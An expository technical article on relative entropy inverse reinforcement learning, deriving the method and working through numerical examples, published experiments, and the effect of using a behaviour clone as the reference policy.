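Relative entropy IRL looks for the smallest change to a reference policy's behaviour that would match the demonstrations, and the learned reward describes that change. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) presents the method, which is designed for tasks whose dynamics are unknown. It fits the reward from one set of trial runs, without solving a new reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate reward.

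### The closest distribution that matches

Suppose every trip has the same number of decisions, $H$. Let $Q(\tau)$ be the probability of trip $\tau$ when the reference policy drives, $f_i^\tau$ the discounted total of feature $i$ along that trip, and $\hat f_i$ the average total in the demonstrations. The method looks for the distribution over trips, $P$, that solves

$$\min_P \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_i^\tau - \hat f_i\Big| \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

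where the probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The objective is the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$. It is infinite if $P$ includes any trip that the reference policy never makes, so the method can only change the probabilities of trips that the reference already allows.

The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ accounts for the error in estimating the demonstrator's feature expectations from a few demonstrations. The constraints don't require the demonstrator to be optimal. Boularias and colleagues also point out that matching the features within these tolerances limits the difference in expected return under the learned reward to $\sum_i \epsilon_i|\theta_i|$, where $\theta_i$ are the reward weights.

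To solve the problem, they attach a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature and a multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} - \sum_i \theta_i f_i^\tau + \eta + 1 = 0.$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$, and choosing $\eta$ so that the total is 1, gives

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{Q(\tau)\exp\big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\big)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big).$$

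As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the multipliers are the reward weights, so the sum in the exponent is the trip's return. A trip's probability is therefore proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its return. Osa and colleagues note that a reference distribution acts like an extra feature, $\ln Q(\tau)$, with its weight fixed at 1, and that the algorithm could also learn this weight.

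### One driver, two references

Suppose three equally long routes across town have 8, 3 and 1 traffic lights. The driver's logged trips average 3 lights, and the number of lights is the only feature. The table shows the result of fitting the reward from two reference policies, with the tolerance set to zero.

| Route | First reference | Fitted from first | Second reference | Fitted from second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
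| 8 lights | 60% | 14% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 lights | 30% | 50% | 33% | 35% |
| 1 light | 10% | 36% | 33% | 46% |
| Average lights | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Reward per light | | −0.39 | | −0.13 |

Both fitted distributions match the driver's average, but the first reward penalises lights three times as heavily because the first reference passes more lights and so needs a larger correction to match the driver. A reference that already matched the driver's average of 3 lights would give a reward of zero, even if the driver hated traffic lights. Anyone using the learned reward elsewhere therefore needs to know which reference it came from.

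### Fitting the weights

Boularias and colleagues find the weights by maximising the dual function, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \sum_i\theta_i\hat f_i - \ln Z(\theta) - \sum_i|\theta_i|\epsilon_i.$$

The first two terms have the same form as the likelihood in maximum causal entropy IRL, except that $Z$ weights each possible trip by how often the reference policy makes it. The third term is a penalty on large weights, which comes from the tolerance. The function is concave, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill with suitable steps will reach the maximum. Its slope in the direction of weight $i$ is

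$$\hat f_i - \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)f_i^\tau - \alpha_i\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if $\theta_i$ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. Strictly this is a subgradient, because the absolute value has a corner at zero.

With the first reference and no tolerance, the slope at zero is 3.0 − 5.8 = −2.8, so the first step makes the reward for a light negative. With a tolerance of 0.5 lights, the algorithm stops when the average reaches 3.5, and the reward for a light is −0.30 instead of −0.39. With a tolerance of 2.8 or more, the reference already satisfies the constraint, so the best weight is zero and $P$ equals $Q$.

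The choice of tolerance therefore matters. Boularias and colleagues suggest calculating it from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one:

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{2n}}\;\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}\;\big(\max f_i - \min f_i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $\delta$ is the confidence level. For ten demonstrations of 40 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the tolerance for a feature between 0 and 1 is about 13. A car that crosses the finish line once adds at most 1 to that feature's total, so a reward for finishing would stay at zero. These are the settings of the paper's racing experiment apart from the confidence level, which the paper does not give. The method learned a good reward there, so the tolerance was presumably much smaller.

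### Why the dynamics cancel

The slope contains an average over trips drawn from $P$, and $P$ depends on the dynamics through $Q$. Boularias and colleagues factor $Q$ as $Q(\tau) = D(\tau)U(\tau)$, where $D(\tau)$ is the probability of the starting state and all the transitions. $U(\tau)$ is the product of the reference policy's probabilities for the trip's actions.

They then estimate the average by importance sampling, which draws trips from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. A sampling policy $\pi$ makes $N$ trial trips. Its probability of producing a trip is $D(\tau)\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of its own action probabilities. Dividing the desired probability by this one gives the weight

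$$\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\exp\big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\big)}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau\Big).$$

The unknown factor $D(\tau)$ cancels because the trips are sampled on the real roads or in the simulator, so they already contain missed turns as often as they really happen. The constant $Z$ is also unknown, but the same trips provide an estimate of it, so the algorithm divides each weight by the sum of all the weights.

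The reference policy is in the numerator, and the sampling policy is in the denominator. Changing the reference changes the reward that the method is trying to find, as in the table. Changing the sampling policy changes only how accurately a given number of trips can estimate that reward. For example, suppose the sampling policy takes the three routes equally often, so its trips average 4 lights. With the first reference, $U/\pi$ is 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three routes. Before any reward is applied, the weighted average is

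$$\frac{1.8\times 8 + 0.9\times 3 + 0.3\times 1}{1.8+0.9+0.3} = 5.8,$$

which is the average for the first reference.

The sampling policy must give some probability to every trip that matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives this condition for maximum-entropy IRL and adds that the ideal sampling distribution is proportional to the exponential of the return. With a reference policy, the ideal is $P$ itself, which is unknown until the reward has been fitted. A poor sampling policy can cause serious problems on long trips because $U/\pi$ is a product of the ratios at every decision. If the reference gives each of 40 actions a probability of 0.7 and a uniform sampling policy gives each 0.2, $U/\pi$ is about $6\times10^{21}$, and that one trip may outweigh all the others.

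### The algorithm

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to get $\hat f_i$, and set the tolerances $\epsilon_i$.
2. Choose a reference policy and a sampling policy, which may be the same.
3. Run the sampling policy for $N$ trips. For each trip, record the feature totals, $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$.
4. Choose starting values for the reward weights $\theta_i$, such as zero.
5. Give each sampled trip the weight $\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\exp(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau)$, and divide by the sum of these weights.
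6. For each feature, subtract the weighted average of the sampled totals and $\alpha_i\epsilon_i$ from $\hat f_i$. Move $\theta_i$ a small step in the direction of the result.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the reward weights settle.
8. Find a policy that maximises the learned reward, by planning or reinforcement learning.

Steps 5 to 7 need no further driving, since only the exponential changes from one round to the next. Relative entropy IRL therefore avoids solving a planning problem inside the loop, but it still has to solve one in the last step, which requires a map or more trial runs.

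### A uniform reference gives maximum-entropy IRL

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the same number of actions, $|A|$, in every state, then $U(\tau)$ is $|A|^{-H}$ for every trip of $H$ decisions and cancels from $P$. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, a trip's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its return, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Minimising the divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as maximising entropy, because the divergence is a constant minus the entropy. The same holds for a single decision, and *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning as a KL penalty with a reference that is the same in every state.

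*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) points out that the match depends on the trips having equal length. The paper derives both maximum-entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL by minimising the KL divergence from a reference distribution under feature constraints. That distribution contains only the dynamics in maximum-entropy IRL, while in relative entropy IRL it also contains the reference policy's action probabilities.

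A uniform reference policy can favour some routes over others, even when their returns are equal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three routes from A to B that have equal returns. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a road before they divide. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A uniform reference policy takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and relative entropy IRL keeps those proportions because the returns are equal. The extra fork has the same effect as a penalty of 0.69 on each of the last two routes.

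Snoswell and colleagues also suggest replacing $U(\tau)$ with 1 so that the sampling method can be used for maximum-entropy IRL. They expect this to favour shorter trips. But with a uniform sampling policy and four actions, the formula multiplies a trip's weight by four for every extra decision, which appears to favour longer trips.

### Lucky transitions

Relative entropy IRL has the same risk-seeking flaw as maximum-entropy IRL when outcomes are uncertain. It searches for $P$ among all distributions over trips, including ones that no driver could produce. The formula can therefore make lucky trips more probable and unlucky ones less probable, even though the driver made the same choices in both.

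Gleave and Toyer give an example with two roads, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. The safe road always reaches the goal, for a reward of 1. The risky road reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Add a reference policy that takes each road half the time, and ignore discounting. Relative entropy IRL then gives these probabilities:

| Trip | Reference, $Q$ | Return | Fitted, $P$ |
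|---|---|---|---|
| Safe road | 50% | 1 | 67% |
| Risky road, reaches the goal | 25% | 1 | 33% |
| Risky road, fails | 25% | −100 | about 0% |

The fitted distribution $P$ takes the risky road on a third of trips and never fails, so its average return is 1. A real driver who took the risky road that often would fail on one trip in six, for an average return of about −16. The difference in return is at most $\sum_i\epsilon_i|\theta_i|$ for $P$, but this limit need not hold for a policy extracted from $P$ when outcomes are uncertain.

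The flaw can also distort the reward. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the safe road, the only features are reaching the goal and failing, and the tolerance allows a failure rate of 1%. Relative entropy IRL can meet that tolerance by making the reward for failure only 3.5 lower than the reward for success, because the fitted trips can still use the risky road as long as they succeed. A planner using this reward would calculate the risky road's expected loss as about 1.75 and take that road whenever the penalty for the safe road's extra time was larger.

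Maximum causal entropy fixes this problem. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for information that arrives one step at a time. It averages over outcomes first, which gives the risky road a value of −49.5 under the true rewards, so the model almost never takes it. From the demonstrations with no failures, a causal model with the same 1% tolerance would infer a penalty of 7.8, more than twice as large. That is still far below the true difference of 101, because a driver who never takes the risk reveals little about how bad failure would be.

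In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced the original formula for uncertain outcomes as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. This was reasonable for their application, predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh, because they modelled the road network as deterministic, but it is less reasonable for a car that often fails to brake.

### The 2011 experiments

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack, a grid and a ball-in-a-cup game. They compared it with three others:

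- a model-based version of maximum-entropy IRL, which estimated the transition probabilities from uniformly sampled trips;
- a model-free version of maximum margin planning, an older IRL method, which used reinforcement learning to find a policy at every step;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which imitated the demonstrator directly.

On the racetrack and the grid, they scored each IRL method by computing the optimal policy for its learned reward with the true transition probabilities. This separates the quality of the reward from the quality of the reinforcement learning, but it also gives the final policies exact knowledge of the transitions, which the classifier's policy did not have.

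The racetrack had 5,100 states, each combining a position and a velocity. The five actions were to accelerate or brake along either axis, or do nothing. A change of speed succeeded 90% of the time at low velocity but only 20% at high velocity. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for leaving the track. The IRL methods had ten demonstrations of 40 steps each and three features: the finish line, leaving the track and a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every trip of equal length, so it cancels from $P$, and the method had only two weights to learn.

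Both relative entropy IRL and model-based maximum-entropy IRL learned rewards close to the true one and produced nearly optimal policies. The model-based method had considerable help, because the researchers gave it the possible next states for each action, so it only had to estimate the success probability. Maximum margin planning did worse because its reinforcement learning needed many more trips.

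The grid had 50 by 50 cells. Each move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the learner to a random neighbouring cell. The goal in one corner had a reward of 1, and about a third of the other cells had a reward of −1. The IRL methods again had ten demonstrations, this time each 100 steps long and starting from a random cell.

Model-based maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward for the goal, and its policies had an average return of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this failure to the random starting cells, which made the model of the dynamics inaccurate. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one with only ten sampled trips.

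Ten trips may have been enough partly because of how the algorithm handles missing data. Ten random trips of 100 steps can visit at most 1,010 of the 2,500 cells, and they may well miss the goal. If they do, the weighted average for a goal feature is zero whatever its reward. As long as the demonstrations reach the goal more often than the tolerance, the algorithm then keeps raising that reward until training stops. The planner correctly heads for the goal, but the size of the reward depends on how long training ran.

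Many actions failed in these two experiments, yet the learned rewards were close to the true ones. The flaw with lucky transitions therefore doesn't ruin the method in every random environment, though neither task had a rare disaster like the one on the risky road.

In the ball-in-a-cup game, the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in the cup. Positions, velocities and actions are continuous, and no available model described the dynamics accurately, so the researchers left out the model-based method. They recorded 17 human movements by motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. The reward had 29 features for each of ten time windows, 290 in total, including the distance between ball and cup.

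The policy trained on the learned reward caught the ball in every trial once the method had used 1,000 sampled trajectories, while maximum margin planning needed more. The result is an average over three runs. Two choices made the task easier. First, one of the features was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success. Second, a search from scratch was infeasible, so the policy search started from the seven remaining human movements, altered slightly so that they missed, and the learned reward only had to be good enough to correct a near miss.

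### Direct imitation and the missing clone

The classifier was the only direct-imitation baseline. In a state where the demonstrator had acted, it took the most common recorded action. In other states, it widened its search until it found at least one such state, then took a majority vote of the recorded actions. It measured distance by the shortest path that the dynamics allowed, so it used some knowledge of the track, unlike an ordinary clone. It was not trained with cross-entropy and gave no action probabilities.

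On the racetrack, the classifier became optimal after about 100 demonstrations. The IRL methods had only ten, but Boularias and colleagues warn that the results can't be compared directly. The horizontal axis of their graphs counts demonstrations for the classifier and mostly sampled trips for the IRL methods. Ten demonstrations, many trial runs and an exact map for the final planning seem to have done about as well as 100 demonstrations. Which is preferable depends on how hard demonstrations are to obtain compared with trial runs and a map. The ball-in-a-cup experiment had no direct-imitation baseline.

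The paper also reports no experiment that used a clone as the reference or sampling policy. A uniform policy generated the sampled trips on the racetrack and the grid. Boularias and colleagues do not state which reference policy they used, and did not compare different ones. If the reference was uniform too, every ratio $U/\pi$ was 1, and the method was maximum-entropy IRL with its gradient estimated from samples. The comparison with the model-based version would then test whether sampling works better than learning a model, not whether a well-chosen reference helps.

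## What changes when the reference policy is itself a clone?

If a clone already matches the demonstrator's feature expectations within the tolerance, relative entropy IRL returns a reward of zero, because it finds the smallest correction to its reference policy and no correction is needed. Otherwise, the learned reward describes only what the clone failed to reproduce.

### Why the reward vanishes

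The result follows from the dual function that Boularias and colleagues maximise. Write $\mathbb{E}_Q[f_i]$ for the average total of feature $i$ when the clone drives. The term $\ln Z(\theta)$ is the logarithm of the average exponentiated return over the clone's trips, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least the average return. Substituting that into the dual function gives

$$g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_i |\theta_i|\Big(\big|\hat f_i - \mathbb{E}_Q[f_i]\big| - \epsilon_i\Big).$$

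If the clone is within the tolerance on every feature, no bracket is positive, so $g$ cannot exceed 0. It equals 0 at $\theta = 0$, so zero weights are optimal and the fitted distribution is the clone's. If the clone is strictly inside every tolerance, zero weights are the only optimum. With a fixed step size, the weights would hover around zero, because the tolerance term pushes each weight back whenever it moves away.

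A low cross-entropy loss does not guarantee this condition, because the condition concerns the clone's own trips. A clone with an independent 1% chance of error at each decision completes 37% of 100-decision trips without an error. If any error stops the car from arriving and the demonstrator always arrives, a tolerance of 1% gives a fitted reward of 5.1 for arriving. With a clone as the reference, the method therefore measures how far the clone has drifted, but someone must first run the clone on the road or in a simulator.

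Matching features is also weaker than matching behaviour. Suppose the driver whose trips average 3 traffic lights always uses the 3-light route. A clone that uses the 8-light route on 29% of trips and the 1-light route on 71% also averages 3 lights, so its learned reward for lights is zero although it never takes the driver's route. Even a badly overfitted clone can match the features. On deterministic roads, a table-based clone of a single logged trip repeats that trip exactly, provided the trip never crosses the same corner twice. The method adds nothing in this case because the clone already matches every feature total in the log.

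### A goal that moves

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. Action A leads to a goal, and the demonstrator takes it 80% of the time. Reaching the goal is the only feature, and the tolerance is zero. If the reference takes A with probability $q$, the fitted weight for the goal is

$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Suppose action B leads to the goal instead. The model's reference policy and learned reward stay the same, and only the destination of each action changes.

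| Reference policy | Takes A | Goal weight | Takes B after the goal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1.39 | 80% |
| Underfitted clone | 60% | 0.98 | 64% |
| Exact clone | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| Overconfident clone | 90% | −0.81 | 5% |

All four models reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, with an 80% probability of A before the change. They differ in how much of that preference depends on the goal and how much on the action itself. The preference depends entirely on the goal and moves with it when the reference is uniform, but it depends entirely on action A and stays there when the reference is an exact clone.

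The most troubling case is the overconfident clone, which takes A more often than the demonstrator did. The reward corrects for this by penalising reaching the goal, so anyone who read it as a description of what the demonstrator wanted would conclude that the demonstrator wanted to avoid the goal.

The clone's log-probabilities supply what is missing. Writing out the reference policy's part of the fitted distribution gives

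$$P(\tau\mid\theta) \propto D(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau + \sum_t \ln \pi_{\text{clone}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

When the reference is a clone, the full explanation of the behaviour is the learned reward plus the clone's log-probability for each action. Under a uniform reference, the return would be the whole exponent. The sum is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B with the underfitted clone, and −0.22 and −1.61 with the exact clone. The difference between A and B is 1.39 in both cases, the same as with the uniform reference.

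In *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, Uchibe and Doya (2020) derive a similar sum for each decision. Their learner receives an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for departing from a given policy, and that policy's log-probabilities are added to the reward in the soft value. The weights on the bonus and the penalty allow a compromise between a uniform reference and a clone. If both weights are 0.5 and the given policy is the exact clone, its log-probabilities count half. The goal weight is then 0.69, and the model takes B half the time after the goal moves.

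Which prediction is correct depends on why the demonstrator acted as they did. If they wanted the goal, 80% is correct, but if they just like road A, the exact clone's 20% is correct. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions. Anyone who uses a clone as the reference is assuming that everything the clone learned is habit, and that only the behaviour it didn't learn reflects the demonstrator's purpose.

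The remainder can also be mostly noise. With 100 demonstrations, the observed share of A has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which gives the goal weight a standard error of about 0.25. That is small compared with the weight of 1.39 under a uniform reference, but a clone that takes A 78% of the time needs a correction of only 0.12, less than half the standard error. Adding a tolerance helps avoid fitting this noise, but it also leaves real errors uncorrected. With a tolerance of 0.2, the 60% clone satisfies the constraint and its goal weight falls to zero, while the uniform reference still gives 0.41.

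### What a cloned reference gains

A clone's trips resemble the demonstrator's. If the clone is also the sampling policy, the ratio $U/\pi$ is 1 for every trip, so each trip's weight is its exponentiated return. When the clone needs little correction, all the weights are close to 1.

Suppose a trip has 40 independent decisions like the one above, and each reference policy generates its own samples. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted trips that would be as informative as the weighted sample. At the fitted reward, a million trips have an effective sample size of about 5 if they come from the uniform policy, about 2,100 if they come from the 60% clone, and the full million if they come from the exact clone.

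The other gain is a final policy that stays close to the data. This requires changing the last step of the algorithm, which finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. With an exact clone the reward is zero, so every policy maximises it and the planner could return any of them. The planner instead has to maximise the return minus the KL divergence from the clone, an objective also commonly used to fine-tune language models. When the reward is zero, the clone maximises this objective.

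Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that keeping the learner near the demonstrator's data helps. They did this by using offline reinforcement-learning algorithms in the inner loop of IRL. The algorithms that worked better as offline learners also worked better inside IRL, and a strong one matched the demonstrator with significantly less data than earlier methods needed. These results concern how the policy is trained and do not show that a reward measured relative to a clone is useful.

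### What it loses

A clone of a careful driver rarely does anything bad, so the method can learn little from it about bad behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator never crashes and the tolerance is 1%. A uniform reference policy that crashes on 30% of trips needs correcting, so the fitted reward for a crash is −3.75. A clone that crashes on 0.5% of trips is already within the tolerance, so the fitted reward is zero.

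As long as the planner keeps the clone as its reference, the policy avoids crashes about as well as the clone does. If an engineer trains a different robot on the reward alone, nothing discourages that robot from crashing, because most of what the demonstrator cared about is in the clone's log-probabilities and not in the reward. Those log-probabilities refer to particular actions in particular states, so they may be meaningless on a new map or for a robot with a different body.

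### The same clone as a sampling policy

An engineer can get most of the statistical benefit without changing the reward by keeping a uniform reference and using the clone only to generate trips. In the two-action example, 100 samples from the exact clone contain about 80 of A and 20 of B. Each sample is weighted by $U/\pi$, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted counts are 50 and 50, as if the uniform policy had made the trips. The goal weight is therefore 1.39, and the model takes B 80% of the time after the goal moves.

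The weights are also steady at the solution. With a goal weight of 1.39, the reward multiplies A's weight by 4, giving 2.5 for both actions. In general, $U$ times the exponentiated return is proportional to the fitted distribution, so the spread of the weights at the solution depends only on how closely the sampling policy matches that distribution, and using a cloned reference does not reduce it further.

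The weights vary wildly at the start of fitting. Over 40 decisions with the reward still at zero, a million trips from the exact clone would be worth less than one trip from the uniform policy. This variation matters less than it seems when the reward is linear and the set of trips is fixed, because the estimated objective is concave and starting with such uneven weights does not change its maximum.

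Missing trips are a more serious problem, since no weight can correct for an event that the sampling policy never produces. Shkurti's lecture slides, *Imitation Learning for Robotics*, list this as a source of bias. If a clone crashes once in 10,000 trips, 1,000 sampled trips have a 90% chance of containing no crash. The reward for crashing then stays at zero, as it would with a cloned reference. The obvious remedy is to mix in trips from a clumsier policy and divide by the average of the two policies' probabilities for each trip.

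### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used a controller fitted to the demonstrations in this second role. Its method is a form of maximum-entropy IRL that learns a cost (a negative reward) and has no separate reference policy.

The algorithm starts with either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. The robot makes some trial runs, and the algorithm updates a neural-network cost using all the runs so far. It then improves the controller under the new cost, limiting the change with a KL constraint, and repeats. The controller therefore shifts towards trajectories that have low cost under the current estimate. Arora and Doshi describe this as updating the "baseline policy", but the controller is a sampling policy, not a reference, because the importance weights divide out its probabilities.

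Finn and colleagues compared the method with relative entropy IRL and another sample-based method on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with an arm and inserting a peg into a hole. They gave the two older methods samples from either a random controller or the fitted one. More samples generally did not help these methods, because every sample came from the same fixed distribution.

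The tasks were placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup, both on a real two-armed robot. Each task had 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and every method started from a controller that roughly tracked the average demonstration. The score for the plate task is the success rate, and the score for pouring is the share of 15 almonds that reached the cup. The last column shows the results after the researchers trained a new controller on the finished cost.

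| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Guided cost learning, cost reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Using more trial runs to learn the cost does not explain the difference. On the dish task, relative entropy IRL used 100 runs and guided cost learning used 90. On the pouring task, relative entropy IRL used 150 runs for each of two cup positions, while guided cost learning used 75 and 130.

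The last column is the fairer comparison of the learned costs, since guided cost learning otherwise keeps the controller it trained along the way. In that column, guided cost learning leads on pouring by 34% to 10%. Finn and colleagues say that their costs for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. The published scores leave out the fitted controller by itself, so we cannot tell from them how much either method improved on a simple clone.

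The experiment is good evidence for adapting the sampling policy. It is not evidence against a cloned reference, because it used the fitted controller only to generate samples.

In another test, closer to this question, they generated 40 demonstrations from known distributions over the movements of a point mass, so they could check the result exactly. With importance weights, the method came close to the true distribution. When they left the weights out, as some earlier work had recommended, it found a similar average movement but greatly overestimated the variance.

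Leaving out the weights makes the sampling policy the reference, which would explain this. The method then fits the sampling distribution times the exponential of minus the cost to the demonstrations, but the controller acts on the cost alone. If the sampling policy has already settled on the exponential of minus the cost, the product is the exponential of minus twice the cost. For Gaussian movements, the controller's variance is then twice the demonstrator's. Finn and colleagues sampled from a mixture of controllers, so the factor need not be exactly two, but the controller still varies more than the demonstrator because the cost accounts for only part of the demonstrated behaviour.

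### Whose rallies were the reference in table tennis?

Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied relative entropy IRL to human matches. They recorded seven players against the same skilled opponent, in cooperative and competitive games. Only one player beat the opponent in the fully competitive game, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and that player's rallies became the demonstrations. The comparison data came from the five naive players, the other skilled player and the cooperative games.

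Muelling and colleagues nominally used a uniform reference distribution. They explain that a reference can encode prior preferences and constraints, which is useful when transferring a policy to a robot, but that they mainly wanted the most informative reward. They did not use a clone of the winning player, which would already have captured the strategy they were trying to find.

The published algorithm instead calculates the fitted distribution over the losing and cooperative rallies without dividing by the probability that those players would produce each rally. A uniform $Q$ then cancels, and every recorded rally starts with equal weight. Since common shots appear in many rallies, the mixture of losing and cooperative play is in effect the reference. The text mentions importance sampling, so the code may have included a correction, but estimating one would have required a model of how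 each player chooses shots.

The learned weights are easiest to interpret as differences between this expert's play and the other play. Apart from winning the rally, the most influential features were where and at what angle the ball bounced, and how far it landed from the opponent's racket. The expert tended to play diagonally to the backhand side and then, just before winning a point, away from the opponent. Ball speed received little weight, but it may still matter in table tennis, since the weight would also be small if the losing players hit the ball about as fast.

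Muelling and colleagues tested the reward on held-out rallies, without the feature for winning or losing. For relative entropy IRL, the expert's average reward per shot was higher than every other player's, by 0.11 to 0.80. The smallest gap was to a naive player who lost 17 to 33, rather than to the skilled player who lost 20 to 33. The researchers suggest that the naive player chose shots well but executed them badly, or that the features missed something. Because the study had only one expert and one opponent, the reward may describe how to beat that opponent more than how to play table tennis. The study also did not train a player or a robot on the reward, so it does not show whether the reward could produce good play.

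### Choosing between uniform, novice and clone

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to use a fitted clone as the reference in relative entropy IRL and compare it with other references. Several methods combine clones with reference policies, but they use the clone as an estimate of the demonstrator. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) builds a reward from a clone relative to a prior policy. A follow-up, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), uses a uniform prior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also estimates the demonstrator with a clone, trained with log loss.

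The closest test comes from Chen and colleagues, who used a different IRL method with an explicit reference policy. They compared a uniform reference with a Gaussian policy from a neural network, which they froze before training and did not fit to the demonstrations. The table gives the returns on simulated movement tasks.

| Task | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
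| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

Changing the reference raised the return in some cases and lowered it in others, though in Walker2d the difference was within one standard deviation of the Gaussian results. The experiment confirms that the choice of reference matters in practice, but it doesn't show what effect a clone would have.

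The method trains a clone and subtracts the gradient of the reference's log-probability from the gradient of the clone's. It uses the difference to determine how the value changes with the action. Their equations suggest that if the reference were the same clone, the difference would be zero everywhere, and the gradients would give no reason to prefer one action to another.

Without a direct experiment, the choice has to rest on what the reward is for. Suppose the demonstrator stays on the road on 99% of trips and takes a quiet route on 80%. If these two features are independent under each reference, zero tolerance gives these weights:

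| Reference | Stays on the road | Takes the quiet route | Weight for the road | Weight for the quiet route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 50% | 5.98 | 1.39 |
| Novice | 99% | 30% | 0 | 2.23 |
| Clone | 99% | 75% | 0 | 0.29 |

A uniform reference is the safest choice if another planner will use the reward, because it is the only one of the three here that produces a reward that gives any value to staying on the road. A novice reference suits a study of skill, such as the table-tennis one, because it removes from the reward what every player can already do. A cloned reference suits repairing a clone on the same task. Before fitting any reward, it is worth running the clone and comparing its feature totals with the log's to see whether anything needs repair. Anyone who publishes a reward fitted with a cloned reference should publish the clone too.

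## Can a reward be read off a cloned policy?

The logarithm of a clone's action probabilities is a reward that explains the clone's behaviour perfectly. But infinitely many other rewards explain it equally well, and demonstrations from one environment are not enough to distinguish between them.

### The log-policy reward

Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and set $R(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$. If every state has a soft value of zero, the soft Bellman equations give $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$ and

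$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)\big) = \log 1 = 0,$$

which agrees with the starting assumption. The soft-optimal policy is $\exp(Q - V)$, which is $\pi$ itself.

A flexible enough clone can represent any soft-optimal policy, and any clone without zero probabilities is soft-optimal when its own log-probabilities are used as the reward. IRL with a separate free reward for every state and action therefore fits the data no better than cloning. The only technical problem arises when a table-based clone gives zero probability to roads the driver never took. The log-policy reward for those roads is minus infinity, so the clone first needs a small minimum probability for each action.

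Every state has the same value under this reward, so looking ahead makes no difference. A soft planner therefore returns the original policy for any discount factor and any dynamics. For example, it would choose the same turns as the clone even if every junction in the city were rebuilt.

### Many rewards, one policy

Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives all the other rewards. Since $\log\pi = Q - V$ and $Q$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

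$$R(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that $V$ can be replaced by any function of the state. Each choice gives exactly one reward for which $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy and the chosen function is its soft value, and every reward that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal can be obtained this way.

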